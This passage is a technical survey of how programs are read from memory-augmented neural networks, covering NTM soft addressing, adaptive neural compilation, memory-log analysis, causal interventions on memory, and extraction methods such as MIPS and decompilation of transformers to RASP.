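Soft operations would cause trouble even if every line and variable had a known place. With the shift weights from *Neural Turing Machines* (0.1 for one cell back, 0.8 for no move and 0.1 for one cell forward), a head that starts entirely on one cell has this weighting after two steps:

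$$(0.01,\ 0.16,\ 0.66,\ 0.16,\ 0.01)$$

The middle figure is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ because the head can either stay put twice or move away and come back.

One can think of this as nine runs, since each of the two steps has three possible shifts. A conventional program would execute one of these runs, whereas the NTM executes all nine together. The weighting gives only the total for each cell, so it does not show that 0.02 of the 0.66 comes from runs that left the cell and returned.

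After 20 such steps the largest weight would be only about 0.2. Sharpening prevents this. If the head sharpens with an exponent of 2 after every shift, the peak is about 0.97 after the first step and settles at about 0.96. Plots of the copying network show every weighting focused sharply on one cell, so here a translator could reasonably replace each weighting with a single address. That won't always work. The controller sets the exponent afresh at each step, and no exponent can break a tie between two cells with 0.5 each. (Stack pointers in differentiable interpreters blur in a similar way.)

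The network can't be described as a weighted collection of ordinary runs, because the controller receives a blend of the values they read and responds to it nonlinearly. Suppose one run would read 0 and another 1, and the controller takes some special action only for values between 0.4 and 0.6. Neither run would trigger the action alone, but an even blend of the two values is 0.5, which would.

The strength of a soft write can also carry information. In one of the 2014 tasks, an NTM had to learn how often a 1 followed each pattern of five bits, and its writes grew fainter as the same pattern recurred. *Neural Turing Machines* suggests that the memory was recording a ratio instead of counts. The write equations allow this. If a full erase and an add vector $x$ act with strength $1/n$ on the $n$th occasion, the cell changes from $m$ to $m(1 - 1/n) + x/n$, which is the running average of the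 add vectors. Rounding every write to full strength would leave only the latest value.

### A controller with one row per line

Bunel and colleagues built a machine whose weights do correspond to lines of code, and then trained it by gradient descent. The machine has a line counter and no hidden state, so it shows how much trouble soft operations cause by themselves.

The machine has a memory tape and a few registers, all holding integers. It has eleven instructions: STOP, ZERO, INC, DEC, ADD, SUB, MIN, MAX, READ, WRITE and JEZ, which jumps to another line if its first argument is zero. Each command specifies an instruction, two registers for its arguments and one for the result, so {ADD, 2, 3, 1} puts the sum of registers 2 and 3 into register 1. An instruction register contains the current line number and goes up by one after each step unless a JEZ changes it.

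The controller consists of four weight matrices, one for each part of the command. Let $I_t$ be a vector with a 1 at the current line number and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$e_t = W_e I_t, \quad a_t = W_a I_t, \quad b_t = W_b I_t, \quad o_t = W_o I_t$$

and each multiplication just selects the weights stored for that line, which the paper lays out as one row. The controller never receives the data. Data can affect the order of the instructions only through JEZ, whereas in an NTM any value read from memory can influence any command.

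A compiler can fill in these rows from a written program, with no training. In tests, the compiled networks solved their tasks exactly on inputs of any length. Bunel and colleagues argue that one can rewrite any assembly-language program in these eleven instructions, so the controller's simplicity doesn't limit what it can express.

To make the machine trainable, every integer was replaced with a probability distribution over its possible values, and every choice with a blend of the options. Training used gradient descent to search for a faster version of a correct general program that still worked on data with some regularity. The loss penalised wrong answers, extra steps, failing to halt and stopping before the answer was ready. Exact compiled weights give almost no gradient, so training started from a softened copy, in which the right choice was the most probable but not certain.

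The ListK task shows what a good outcome looks like. It asks for the $k$th element of a linked list, whose elements can normally be anywhere in memory, so the general program has to follow the links one by one. In the training data the elements were always next to each other and in order. After training, the most probable choice in each row gave this program (arguments that an instruction ignores are left out):

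```
0: R2 = READ(R2)       # k
1: R6 = READ(R3)       # where to put the answer
2: R1 = ADD(R1, R2)    # 3 + k
3: R2 = DEC(R2)        # k - 1
4: R7 = MAX(R2, R1)    # never used
5: R7 = INC(R6)        # never used
6: R1 = ADD(R1, R2)    # 2k + 2
7: R1 = READ(R1)       # the element
8: R7 = WRITE(R6, R1)
9: R7 = STOP()
```

The program no longer loops. It calculates the address directly and works for any $k$, as long as the list is in order. Lines 4 and 5 do nothing useful, but removing them would require moving several later rows up together, and gradient descent makes only small local changes.

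### Three levels of interpretability

How much of the program a reader can recover depends on which choices still spread their probability over several options after training. If every row puts nearly all its probability on one option, the weights translate into code line by line, as in the listing above.

If only the jumps are soft, an exact program still exists, but it has more lines than the controller has rows. Bunel and colleagues give an example in which the scores for choosing among three registers are (20, 5, −20) on one line and (−20, 5, 20) on another. (The paper prints the middle score as 10, but the conclusion is the same.) The first line selects register 1 and the second selects register 3, both with near certainty. If a soft jump leaves the instruction register half on each line, the controller averages the scores to (0, 5, 0) and selects register 2, which neither row selects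 on its own, with a probability of about 0.99. With these scores, register 2 is the most likely choice whenever each line's share is between 37.5% and 62.5%. A translator can still write each such blend as a separate case in an if-statement, and the resulting program takes the same number of steps.

Bunel and colleagues say that if any other instruction or argument is soft, no one can recover a program as efficient as the learned one.

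The researchers trained on each of six tasks from 100 random seeds. A run succeeded if its program was correct on all test cases with the same regularity and took fewer steps on average than the starting program. The table gives the average steps for the starting program, the best learned program and the researchers' ideal program for the restricted data.

| Task | What was special about the data | Start | Learned | Ideal | Success rate | Equally fast discrete program? |
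|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access an array element | Always the same index | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% | Yes, line for line |
| Swap two elements | Always the same two positions | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% | Yes, line for line |
| ListK | List in order in memory | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% | Yes, sometimes with added cases |
| Addition | Nothing; the starting program added by repeated increments | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% | Yes |
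| Sort | Only the start of the array unsorted | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% | Yes |
| Increment every element | Fixed length, all elements equal | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% | No |

Some of the ListK programs with soft jumps worked only for the values of $k$ in their training data, even though they could be translated exactly.

### A learned program with no discrete equivalent

On the Increment task the learned program took 16 steps, less than half the ideal program's 34. It did this by writing softly to many cells at once. If a write puts weight $\text{addr}_i$ on cell $i$, and $\text{val}_j$ is the probability that the value written is $j$, then the probability that the cell contains $j$ becomes

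$$M_{i,j} \leftarrow \text{addr}_i\,\text{val}_j + (1 - \text{addr}_i)\,M_{i,j}$$

If the address is split evenly between two cells, one write gives each cell a one-half probability of containing the new value, and repeating the write raises that probability to three quarters. The learned program ended with a confidence of 0.9 in its output, where an ordinary program would have 1, and the researchers accepted that as correct. Discretising the program would stop the method from working, because each write would then change only one cell.

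A ListK network with soft jumps contains an exact discrete program that is just as fast, and a patient reader can extract it. Searching the Increment network for such a program would fail, however long the search went on. A discrete program can give the same answers, as the 40-step program that training started from does, but it would not describe how the network gets them. It would therefore be no use for predicting what happens if, say, something disturbs one of the soft writes.

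In one published NIPS review of *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016), the reviewer takes it as obvious that no classical program can be recovered when the learned one beats the classical optimum. That follows only if the ideal program is optimal, and there is reason to doubt that it is. The starting program takes six steps for each element and three at the end, so its 40 steps suggest arrays of about six elements. A program without a loop could handle six elements in 14 steps by reading one value, adding one to it, then alternating between writing the result and moving to the next cell. That program might not have fit in the machine, which has only as many rows as memory cells. The learned method of writing to many cells at once has no discrete translation, but some other discrete program may be just as fast.

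### What simpler controllers cost

Gaunt writes that in the NTM and similar networks the program is hidden in the controller, and that one can understand it only by running it on specific inputs. An obvious response is to use a simpler controller, such as a feedforward one, which has no hidden state to decipher.

A feedforward controller is limited in what it can do at each step. Le and colleagues compare an NTM with such a controller to a Turing machine with only one state, which can keep track of whether it is storing or fetching only through what it reads. The controller can compensate by reading and rewriting a memory cell at every step, using the cell as its hidden state. An observer can then see that state, but a controller with only one read head cannot cleanly fetch data from another cell in the same step.

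Whether a feedforward controller is a better choice than an LSTM depends on the task. For copying, the feedforward NTM in the 2014 experiments had about a quarter of the LSTM version's 67,561 parameters. For sorting, it had nearly twice as many parameters as the LSTM version, 508,305 against 269,038, and eight heads to follow instead of five. On associative recall, where the network is given a list of items and must output the one that follows a given item, the feedforward version learned faster but used four heads instead of one.

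The linear controller in *Adaptive Neural Compilation* is even simpler and can express any program, so its drawback is in training. Bunel and colleagues found that for more complex programs, gradient descent reached only solutions close to the starting point, and they doubted that better training heuristics would make the method practical for real applications. Another NIPS reviewer objected that existing networks could already learn such tasks from random starting weights, without a compiled program. Every run in the table began with a correct program, so the success rates of 12% to 84% do not show how often this controller would learn a task from examples alone.

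## Reading the record of memory operations

An NTM's weights are hard to read, but anyone who runs the network can log everything it does to its memory. At each step the log contains the read and write weightings, the erase and add vectors, and the vector that was read. For the copying network on a sequence of 20 vectors, the log holds about 13,000 numbers (316 for each of 41 steps), not far short of the number of weights. It is still much easier to read, because every number in it belongs to a known cell or vector at a known step. If you plot the weightings as a grid, with cells along one side and steps along the other, a head that advances one cell per step appears as a diagonal line.

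An analyst infers a program from a log by proposing an algorithm that would have produced the same operations, then testing it against evidence that wasn't used to propose it. The published analyses differ mostly in how strict that test is.

### From plots to pseudocode

The copying pseudocode came from the log of a single test sequence. In the plots in *Neural Turing Machines*, the write head moves forward one cell for each input, and after the end marker the read head visits the same cells in the same order. The vectors it reads match those the write head added. Each head's pass over the cells appears as a diagonal in the plots and becomes a loop in the pseudocode. The jump between the diagonals becomes the line that returns the head to the start.

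The plots show where the head lands after the jump, but not how it gets there. The researchers attribute the jump to a content match. An analyst could check this by also logging the gate $g_t$, which should be near 1 at that step if they are right.

The network learned a less obvious algorithm for associative recall, a task in which it must output the item that follows a given one. Each item consists of three six-bit vectors, with a delimiter between items. In the plotted run, the query was the second item, and the read head went straight to the three neighbouring cells that held the third.

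The write weightings explained how. The network had also written to memory at each delimiter, when there was no data to store, and it had written a different vector each time. The key it used after the query corresponded to the vector it had written just after the second item. The researchers concluded that the controller stores a compressed code for each item in the cell that follows it, which gives this layout:

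```
item 1 (3 cells) | code 1 | item 2 (3 cells) | code 2 | item 3 (3 cells) | code 3
```

To answer a query, the controller recomputes the item's code, finds the matching cell, moves to the next cell and reads three cells. Someone who saw only the outputs could not distinguish this from a program that compares the query with each stored item in turn.

A complete program would also need the function that turns an item into its code, and that function is still inside the controller. An item has only 18 bits, so one could tabulate the function by running the network on all 262,144 possible items. But the table would be valid only if the code depends only on the item, and with an LSTM controller it could also depend on the controller's hidden state.

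For priority sort, the researchers tested their guess numerically. The network receives 20 vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and must output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Its memory use suggested that the priority determined where each vector went. The researchers therefore fitted a linear function,

$$\text{location} \approx a + b \times \text{priority}$$

and its values closely matched the observed write locations. The read head then moves through the cells in increasing order, which produces the sorted sequence.

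The linear rule is an incomplete program. If each vector went into one cell and the rule spread the priorities evenly over all 128 cells, at least two of the 20 vectors would land in the same cell in about 79% of sequences. The close fit does not show how the network keeps such vectors apart, or whether it always does.

A log can also show why the network made a mistake. In the task of predicting the next bit from the previous five, the read head normally returned to the same cell whenever the same five bits recurred. Before one wrong prediction, it appears to have gone to the cell for 01111 when the preceding bits were 01101.

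### Errors that the pseudocode does not predict

In the repeated-copying task, the plots show the head reading through the sequence six times. Each time, it seems to visit an extra cell that sends it back to the start, much like a "goto" statement. A programmer would write this as a loop with a counter, but the head positions do not show a counter. The network also failed to keep track of the number of repetitions when the researchers requested more than it had seen in training.

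*Neural Turing Machines* suggests that the cause is how the network receives the number of repetitions, as a single value scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With a training range of one to ten, ten repetitions work out to about 1.6 and twenty to about 5.0, which is far above any value used in training. A loop translated from the log would handle twenty repetitions correctly.

The duplicated vector at length 120 is harder to explain, since the pseudocode would produce a perfect copy. At least two faults could have caused it. The read head may have stayed on one cell for two steps, or the write head may have written one vector to two neighbouring cells and every later vector one cell too far along. The published plot of this run shows only the outputs and targets, but a log of the weightings would show which fault occurred. In either case, pseudocode based on a run without errors omits whatever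 limits the precision of the heads.

### Decoding what the cells contain

You can understand most of how a network copies from its head positions, since the task treats all vectors alike. When a network has to reason about its data, you also need to know what the cells contain. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* uses decoders for this, which are simple classifiers that recover the original input from the vector the network wrote.

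In the London Underground test, the DNC receives the map as a list of connections, each a triple of departure station, arrival station and line. It then receives a starting station and a list of lines to take. Each station and line is a three-digit number, so a triple has nine digits. The researchers trained nine logistic regression classifiers, one for each digit, on 40,000 examples. The write weightings showed that each triple went into its own cell, and the classifiers showed which triple was in each cell.

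The researchers then applied the same decoders to a key the network used to search its memory. The last key in their example decoded as a triple with a departure station and a line but no arrival station. This key retrieved a cell containing the whole triple, including the missing station, Tottenham Court Road.

The DNC's controller also sets a "read mode" for each read head, which determines whether the head follows a content match or the order in which the network wrote the cells. One head followed the order of writing to fetch the instructions one by one, while the other looked up connections by content. Together, these observations amount to a short program:

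```python
for line in instructions:                 # one head, in order of writing
    triple = find(memory, station, line)  # the other head, by content
    output(triple)
    station = triple.arrival
```

If each triple takes up one cell, the network should fail once the map has more triples than the memory has cells. The researchers tested this on a network trained with 256 cells by varying the number of triples and the number of cells, and the memory it needed corresponded to the number of triples. This is stronger evidence for the layout than the plots are, because the researchers changed the size of the memory and the result was the one expected from the layout.

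Anyone decoding a DNC also has to track when each operation happens, because the network can reuse its cells. In another experiment, the network had only ten cells to copy ten sequences, one after another, containing 50 vectors in total. The log shows it freeing each cell immediately after reading it and then writing new data there.

The only evidence for the paper's most striking claim, that a DNC learned to make a plan, comes from decoding. In the block puzzle, the network receives several goals before the instruction to carry out one of them. Each goal is a list of constraints, such as "block 6 below block 2". The researchers identified the cells that the network read when it received the chosen goal, and looked up the vectors those cells held when the network last wrote to them, up to about 60 steps before the first move. A classifier given the average of these vectors predicted the first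 move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for a prediction based only on how often each move occurs. The researchers concluded that the network had written its decision to memory before acting on it.

The decoder shows that the memory contained information about the move. But the best first move depends on the goal and the starting board, so a classifier might be able to work out the move from a vector that encodes both, even if the network chooses it later. One test is to replace the stored vectors with ones from an episode with a different board. If the vectors contain a plan, the network should attempt the other episode's first move, even where it makes no sense on the current board.

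### Checking a guess against many runs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, objected that earlier work had offered only conjectures based on plots of single cases. They averaged their logs over 500 runs and also checked the contents of individual cells. They studied an NTM and a network with the same kind of LSTM controller and a stack, a memory that adds and removes entries at the top.

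Both networks learned to reverse sequences of up to five vectors and could also reverse longer sequences. The researchers inferred from the average head positions that the NTM, which had 20 memory cells, starts writing at cell 17, wraps around at the end of the memory and then reads backwards. It would write five vectors to cells 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1, then read them from cells 1, 0, 19, 18 and 17.

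To test this, they restricted the inputs to nine vectors, numbered 1 to 9. They collected the contents of one cell at one step from all 500 runs and labelled each with the input that the proposed algorithm would have stored there. They then plotted the contents with t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors as neighbouring points on a plane. If the algorithm is right, points with the same label should form clusters, and they did. When they labelled the points according to a wrong hypothesis, points with different labels were mixed together.

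Wang and colleagues define a head's position as $p_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, i$, which is already an average over cells and can be misleading. In a 20-cell memory that wraps around, cells 19 and 0 are neighbours, but a weighting split evenly between them gives a position of 9.5, in the middle of the memory, where the head has no weight.

Their other task was arithmetic with the digits 1 to 9. Multiplication and remainder (written as /) come before addition and subtraction, and only the last digit of each intermediate result counts. For example, in 8 + 6 * 3 / 2 − 4, 6 * 3 gives 8, the remainder of 8 / 2 is 0, 8 + 0 is 8, and 8 − 4 is 4. Only the network with a stack could handle expressions with more additions and subtractions than it had seen in training.

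The network's log shows that it emptied the stack at every + or - and pushed an entry at every * or /. The researchers proposed a program that pushes the pair (6, *) when it reaches the * in the example, then combines the pair with the next number, 3. The program also needs five variables outside the stack, including one for the pending + or -, which the researchers assigned to the controller. They ran the cluster test only on stack cells, so those five variables remain a guess.

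Clusters show that a cell contains information about a certain value at a certain step. Any algorithm that puts the same value in the same cell at the same step would be consistent with the clusters, whatever it does with the value afterwards. A person also still has to think of the algorithm, which is the step that automatic extraction methods are meant to replace.

### Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

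Sometimes a user only needs to know which parts of the input mattered for one prediction. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020) used the log to identify these parts in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*. They simplified a DNC so that it could not overwrite cells, because a cell that mixes several inputs is hard to trace back to any of them. Their method, memory tracking, records which input step wrote to each cell and which cells the network reads most strongly when it makes a prediction. It then ranks parts of the input by how often the network reads their cells.

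They first tried it on a task where they knew the right explanation. An agent walks along a corridor of 25 steps and sees a symbol for north or south at each one. A number at the start specifies which symbol gives the correct turn at the end. In trained agents, the relevant step was usually in one of the two most-read cells, and this held at least 60% of the time even in the worst cases.

They also used the Story Cloze Test, which gives a four-sentence story and asks which of two endings is right. Nobody knows in advance which sentence the network relies on, so they gave it one sentence alone and checked whether it still chose the same ending. On the test set, it did so 63.8% of the time with the sentence that memory tracking ranked highest, 55.6% with a random sentence and 53.6% with the lowest-ranked one. The ranking beats a random choice, but the figures don't support La Rosa and colleagues'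 description of the highest-ranked sentences as prime implicants, a term from logic for a minimal set of facts that guarantees a conclusion. Given only the highest-ranked sentence, the network chose a different ending more than a third of the time.

Two control experiments linked the ranking to what the network had learned. In an untrained network, the highest- and lowest-ranked sentences did about equally well, at 56.0% and 55.4%. After training on shuffled labels, the lowest-ranked sentence did better, at 62.8% against 51.8% for the highest-ranked.

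The network's answer combines the controller's direct output with what the heads read from memory. In another experiment, the researchers set the direct output to zero, and accuracy on the story test fell only from 72.1% to 68.8%. So the network can answer mostly from memory. Testing whether it needs the memory would require blanking the read vectors instead. Both tests are worth doing, because some of Taguchi and Tsuruoka's copying networks produced partly correct copies without reading what they had written.

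In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) acknowledges that the network may sometimes ignore what it reads and rely on the controller alone. The method is also less reliable for single words than for whole sentences. An LSTM's state changes little from one step to the next, so the highest score may go to the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

### Tracing slots in a language model

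The same kind of tracing is possible in much larger memories. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, added memory layers to small language models of about 112 million parameters. Each layer has 262,144 slots and retrieves eight of them for every token. The model keeps rewriting its slots by gradient descent during use, so they can store facts from the text it is reading.

In one test, Zhao and Jones hid five six-digit numbers, each with its own four-character ID, in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asked the model for one of the numbers. The model went through the text four times before answering. For each digit of the answer, they listed the slots the model retrieved and the piece of text it was processing when it last wrote to each slot.

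The model gave the right number, 964876. For the first digit, only 7 of the 16 slots it retrieved from its two memory layers had stored the correct next token, and some of the others came from the wrong numbers. For the second digit, 13 of the 16 were correct. Zhao and Jones think that agreement among several slots makes up for errors in individual ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it by erasing or editing slots.

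A list of retrieved slots can also be misleading if the memory hardly affects the output. Each layer has a gate $g_t$ that mixes the retrieved value $\hat{v}_t$ with a value $v_t$ computed from the current token:

$$o_t = g_t\, \hat{v}_t + (1 - g_t)\, v_t$$

In the higher of the two layers, the gate rose mainly for rare names such as "David Ha". When Zhao and Jones added the same memory to models with full attention, which can already attend to any earlier token, the models learned to keep most of their gates near zero. A trace of one of those models would still list eight slots per token in each layer, although those slots would have almost no influence on the answer.

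### Changing what the network reads

Several studies from 2026 test causation directly by altering the contents of memory. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, replaced the value that a video model reads at one step and kept everything else fixed, including the choice of memory locations. Let $S(v)$ be the model's score when it reads the value $v$, $S_0$ its score without any memory content, and $v_{\text{corr}}$ the value it would normally have read. The share of the memory's benefit that survives the replacement is

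$$\rho(v) = \frac{S(v) - S_0}{S(v_{\text{corr}}) - S_0}$$

The results varied widely. SAM 2, a model that follows objects through a video, depends on the correct content. Its score fell from 0.926 to 0.182 when it read the spatial memory of another object. WorldMem, which generates Minecraft video, kept 94.1% of the benefit to image quality when it read a memory of the wrong place on the same route, and 43.7% when the memory came from a different route and landscape. The researchers also added a memory to models that predict future video states. On two of three datasets, these models kept nearly all of the benefit when they read a generic value with no information about the current video. In all of these cases, someone reading a log could see the model retrieve the correct entry and do better with memory than without it.

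Results for other systems vary just as much. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes an experiment that split each run of a note-saving agent into copies that differed only in the notes saved to files. Blank notes reduced the success rate by 14.1 points and notes from another task reduced it by 11.5, so these agents use what they save. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports the opposite for models that reason about images with special memory slots. Filling the slots with zeros, random numbers or fixed vectors changed accuracy by at most 0.027, although the same models responded strongly to changes in the markers around the slots. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of robot-control models, changes to memory affected what happened, but the tests could not establish that the models were using the particular fact they needed.

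*EngramEdit* (2026) explicitly distinguishes observing from intervening. After 2,000 successive edits to the facts in a language model's memory, the researchers grouped inputs by which edited entries they activated. They treat these patterns only as associations. To test whether the model depended on the edits to recall the new facts, they switched off selected edits while it was answering.

Tiwari and colleagues replaced a value at a single read, which measures only the direct effect at that step. In an NTM, what the controller reads now can affect where it writes later, so finding out what would have happened if a cell had held a different value requires changing the cell and letting the run continue. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a review of memory experiments on brains and language models, concludes that nobody can yet trace the complete causal path from one representation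 to complex behaviour in either. A small NTM is a much easier case, because an experimenter can set any memory value and log everything that follows.

The associative-recall algorithm, for example, can be tested on a trained network by swapping the contents of the cells that hold code 1 and code 2 after the network has stored its items. If the algorithm is right, a query with item 1 should now return item 3, and a query with item 2 should return item 2 itself. If the network still gives its original answers, it must find items in some other way, and the proposed algorithm is wrong even though it fits the plots. Without tests like this, a program inferred from a log describes only the runs in that log. One can use a program that passes this test to predict the effects of swapping codes, but a different change, such as erasing part of an item, needs its own experiment.

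## Extracting code from a trained network

Extraction methods use a fixed procedure to turn a trained network into a program, so nobody has to guess the algorithm from a log. They all round continuous numbers to a small set of discrete values, so they work best when training has already pushed the numbers close to such values.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple way to extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network without external memory. You run the network on many sequences, treat each hidden vector as a state and merge the states that you can't tell apart. For each remaining state, you then record the output and the next state for each input symbol. For example, a network that outputs whether it has received an odd number of 1s yields an automaton with two states if its hidden vectors cluster around two points and each 1 moves the network from one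 point to the other.

A finite automaton can't copy sequences of unlimited length, because it can distinguish only a fixed number of situations. For a memory-augmented network, the extracted program also has to include the controller's commands to the memory.

### Automata with a stack

Researchers extracted code from a trained network with external memory more than twenty years before the NTM. In *Higher Order Recurrent Networks and Grammatical Inference*, Giles, Sun and colleagues (1989) connected a recurrent network to an external stack. A finite automaton with a stack, called a pushdown automaton, chooses its next state and stack action from its current state, the input symbol and the symbol on top of the stack. It can check nested brackets to any depth, which a finite automaton without a stack cannot do.

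In *Learning Context-free Grammars*, Das, Giles and Sun (1992) trained networks whose stack could hold fractions of a symbol, so that gradient descent could adjust the amounts. An "action neuron" has a value between −1 and 1. If the value is above 0.1, the network pushes that much of the current input symbol. If it is below −0.1, the network pops an amount equal to the value's magnitude. Suppose the stack holds, from the top down, 0.4 of *a*, 0.5 of *b* and 0.8 of *c*. Pushing 0.6 of *c* and then popping 0.9 removes all of the new *c* and 0.3 of the *a*. The network reads the top 1.0 of the stack, which is now 0.1 of *a*, 0.5 of *b* and 0.4 of *c*.

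The training data were strings labelled legal or illegal, usually of at most ten symbols. After a legal string, the output neuron $S_o$ should be at 1 and the length $L$ of the stack at 0, so the error is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - S_o)^2 + L^2\right]$$

As training proceeds, the amounts pushed and popped should approach 0 or 1, and each reading should approach a single symbol. Das and colleagues then rounded every state and action to get an ordinary pushdown automaton, which can process strings of any length.

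The grammars were small, and the networks often needed hints that marked the point where a string could no longer become legal. Without hints, no network learned either of the two hardest languages. In one, each string is a run of *a*'s followed by *b*'s and *c*'s that together equal the *a*'s in number.

Rounding can also produce an automaton better than the network it came from. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Discrete recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference*, point out that analog recurrent networks can lose track of their state on long strings, which an automaton never does. An automaton that handles every string correctly would therefore not predict the network's errors on long strings.

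### Circuits from a Neural Random-Access Machine

The Neural Random-Access Machine is easier to discretise because its memory cells and registers already represent integers. Kurach and colleagues tested discretised machines on ten tasks. On six of them (accessing an array element, incrementing, copying, reversing, swapping and permuting), the discretised machine gave the same outputs as the original in every test.

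With a feedforward controller, one can write out the whole program. The controller receives only one number from each register, the probability that the register holds zero. After discretisation that number is 0 or 1, so a machine with four registers has at most 16 different controller inputs, and the controller produces one fixed circuit for each. A table of at most 16 circuits can therefore replace the neural network.

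Kurach and colleagues examined the circuits for copying and incrementing by hand and confirmed that they work for arrays of any length, given enough steps. In their copying example, cell 0 contains the destination address, 6, and cells 1 to 5 contain the array. The first step sets up the registers, and every later step uses the same circuit. Their record of the register values fits this loop:

```python
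r2, r3, r4 = 5, 0, 1
for step in range(10):
    memory[r4 + r2] = memory[r4]
    r3, r4 = r4, min(r3 + 1, r2)
```

Register `r2` holds the distance from the source to the destination. The program alternates between two counters, so it needlessly copies every element twice. The `min` stops the pointer at cell 5, the last element. This works because the destination in the training data always begins right after the array, so the distance equals the number of elements.

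The listing also lets a reader predict how the program would behave on inputs outside the training data, which perfect scores on the copying task would not. If the destination were cell 4, and the first step set the distance in the same way, `r2` would be 3 and the program would copy only the first three elements.

Choosing the most probable option at each point gave a clear program, but the discretised machines had error rates of at least 70% on the other four tasks (finding the $k$th element of a linked list, searching a list, merging two arrays and walking a binary tree). The original networks had errors of 1% or less on their training tasks. Kurach and colleagues suggested penalising uncertain choices late in training, an idea that became useful again in 2026.

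### From hidden states to Python

MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, produces ordinary Python. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built it for recurrent networks with no external memory. One small network $f$ updates the hidden state and another, $g$, computes the output:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that correctly answers all 65,536 examples in a test batch. The weights of even a very small network usually look random, partly because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, if you multiply every hidden vector by an invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate, the outputs don't change. MIPS uses this freedom to find an equivalent network whose hidden units interact as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of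 an integer to that integer.

The next step identifies what the hidden states represent. For binary addition, 10,000 hidden vectors form four tight clusters, matching the four possible values of two bits. There are 24 ways to label the clusters with two bits, and MIPS keeps the labelling that leads to the shortest program. In other networks the states form a regular lattice, and a procedure called an integer autoencoder assigns whole numbers to the points. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal $0.2 + 1.5k$ for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5.

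At this point the network has become a finite state machine, and $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables. Symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that reproduce given data, turns the tables into expressions. For bits, MIPS compares several correct Boolean formulas and takes the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then a brute-force search over simple operations. Finally it inserts the formulas into a Python loop. For adding two ten-bit numbers, lowest bit first, its program is equivalent to this one, which has clearer variable names:

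```python
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    total = []
    for x, y in zip(first, second):
        total.append(x ^ y ^ carry)
        carry = int(x + y + carry >= 2)
    return total
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or". The program carries a 1 whenever at least two of the three bits are 1, so the network had learned the method taught in schools.

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that it missed. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's newest model at the time, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. A language model that guesses a formula from examples provides no evidence about how a particular network works, whereas MIPS builds its formulas from the network's own states. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar performance on shared discrete tasks for a transformer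 designed to make extraction easy.

Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that the networks could not learn, so all 62 networks had perfect test scores and the 30 failures were failures of extraction. Some networks were almost finite state machines, but noise put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no exact formula fitted it. Others, such as those that found the most frequent number, kept information in continuous variables. MIPS also handled addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, so its success did not depend only on how hard the task would be for a programmer.

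Python code from this process can also be unpleasant to read. Without the simplifying transformations, the program for summing the last five numbers starts with `a = 198` and `d = 483` and contains lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`. The simplified version stores the five numbers and adds them.

Michaud and colleagues verified the addition program with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorem they checked is for inputs of ten bits each, although they describe the result as covering any binary numbers. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit inputs, so one could also test the program on all of them. The proof shows that the program adds correctly, but not that the network behaves like the program on every input.

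### Decompiling transformers

MIPS depends on a hidden state that passes from step to step. A transformer instead attends to the whole input, so extraction needs a different target language. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) defines a dialect called D-RASP and translates small trained transformers into it.

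A D-RASP program begins with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. `select` scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and `aggregate` takes a weighted average over those positions. `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token.

The translation is exact if the transformer satisfies one condition on layer normalisation. This operation divides each internal vector by its own standard deviation, so the scaling changes with the input. The condition is that a constant $\gamma'$ would do just as well:

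$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\Rightarrow\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

One can then split the vector that passes between layers into a sum, with one term for each route through the network, and give each term its own variable. Many of these variables have one entry per token or position, which makes them much easier to interpret than arbitrary hidden units. However, the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a task to find the most frequent character, the translation of a one-layer model had 56 lines, while a four-layer model's had 16,201,616.

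The next stage removes most of those lines. It attaches an adjustable gate to each part and trains the gates to shut off as many parts as possible without changing the output much. This stage also fits the constant $\gamma'$, since real transformers meet the condition only approximately. Where it can, the method then replaces the remaining matrices and functions with named operations such as "the key equals the query". Both versions of the most-frequent-character program shrank to three lines, which count the characters and give the highest score to the most common one.

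For copying a string without repeated tokens, the recovered program comes down to this:

```
previous  = the token before each position
candidate = the token at the position where previous == current token
output candidate
```

If the string is "k d a" and the model has just written "k", it finds the position whose previous token was "k" and writes the token there, "d". The published program also has rules for starting and stopping. Theorists had already proposed this mechanism for copying, and the decompiler recovered it automatically.

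Huang and colleagues trained models on sequences of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of 51 to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's prediction at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs up to length 150.

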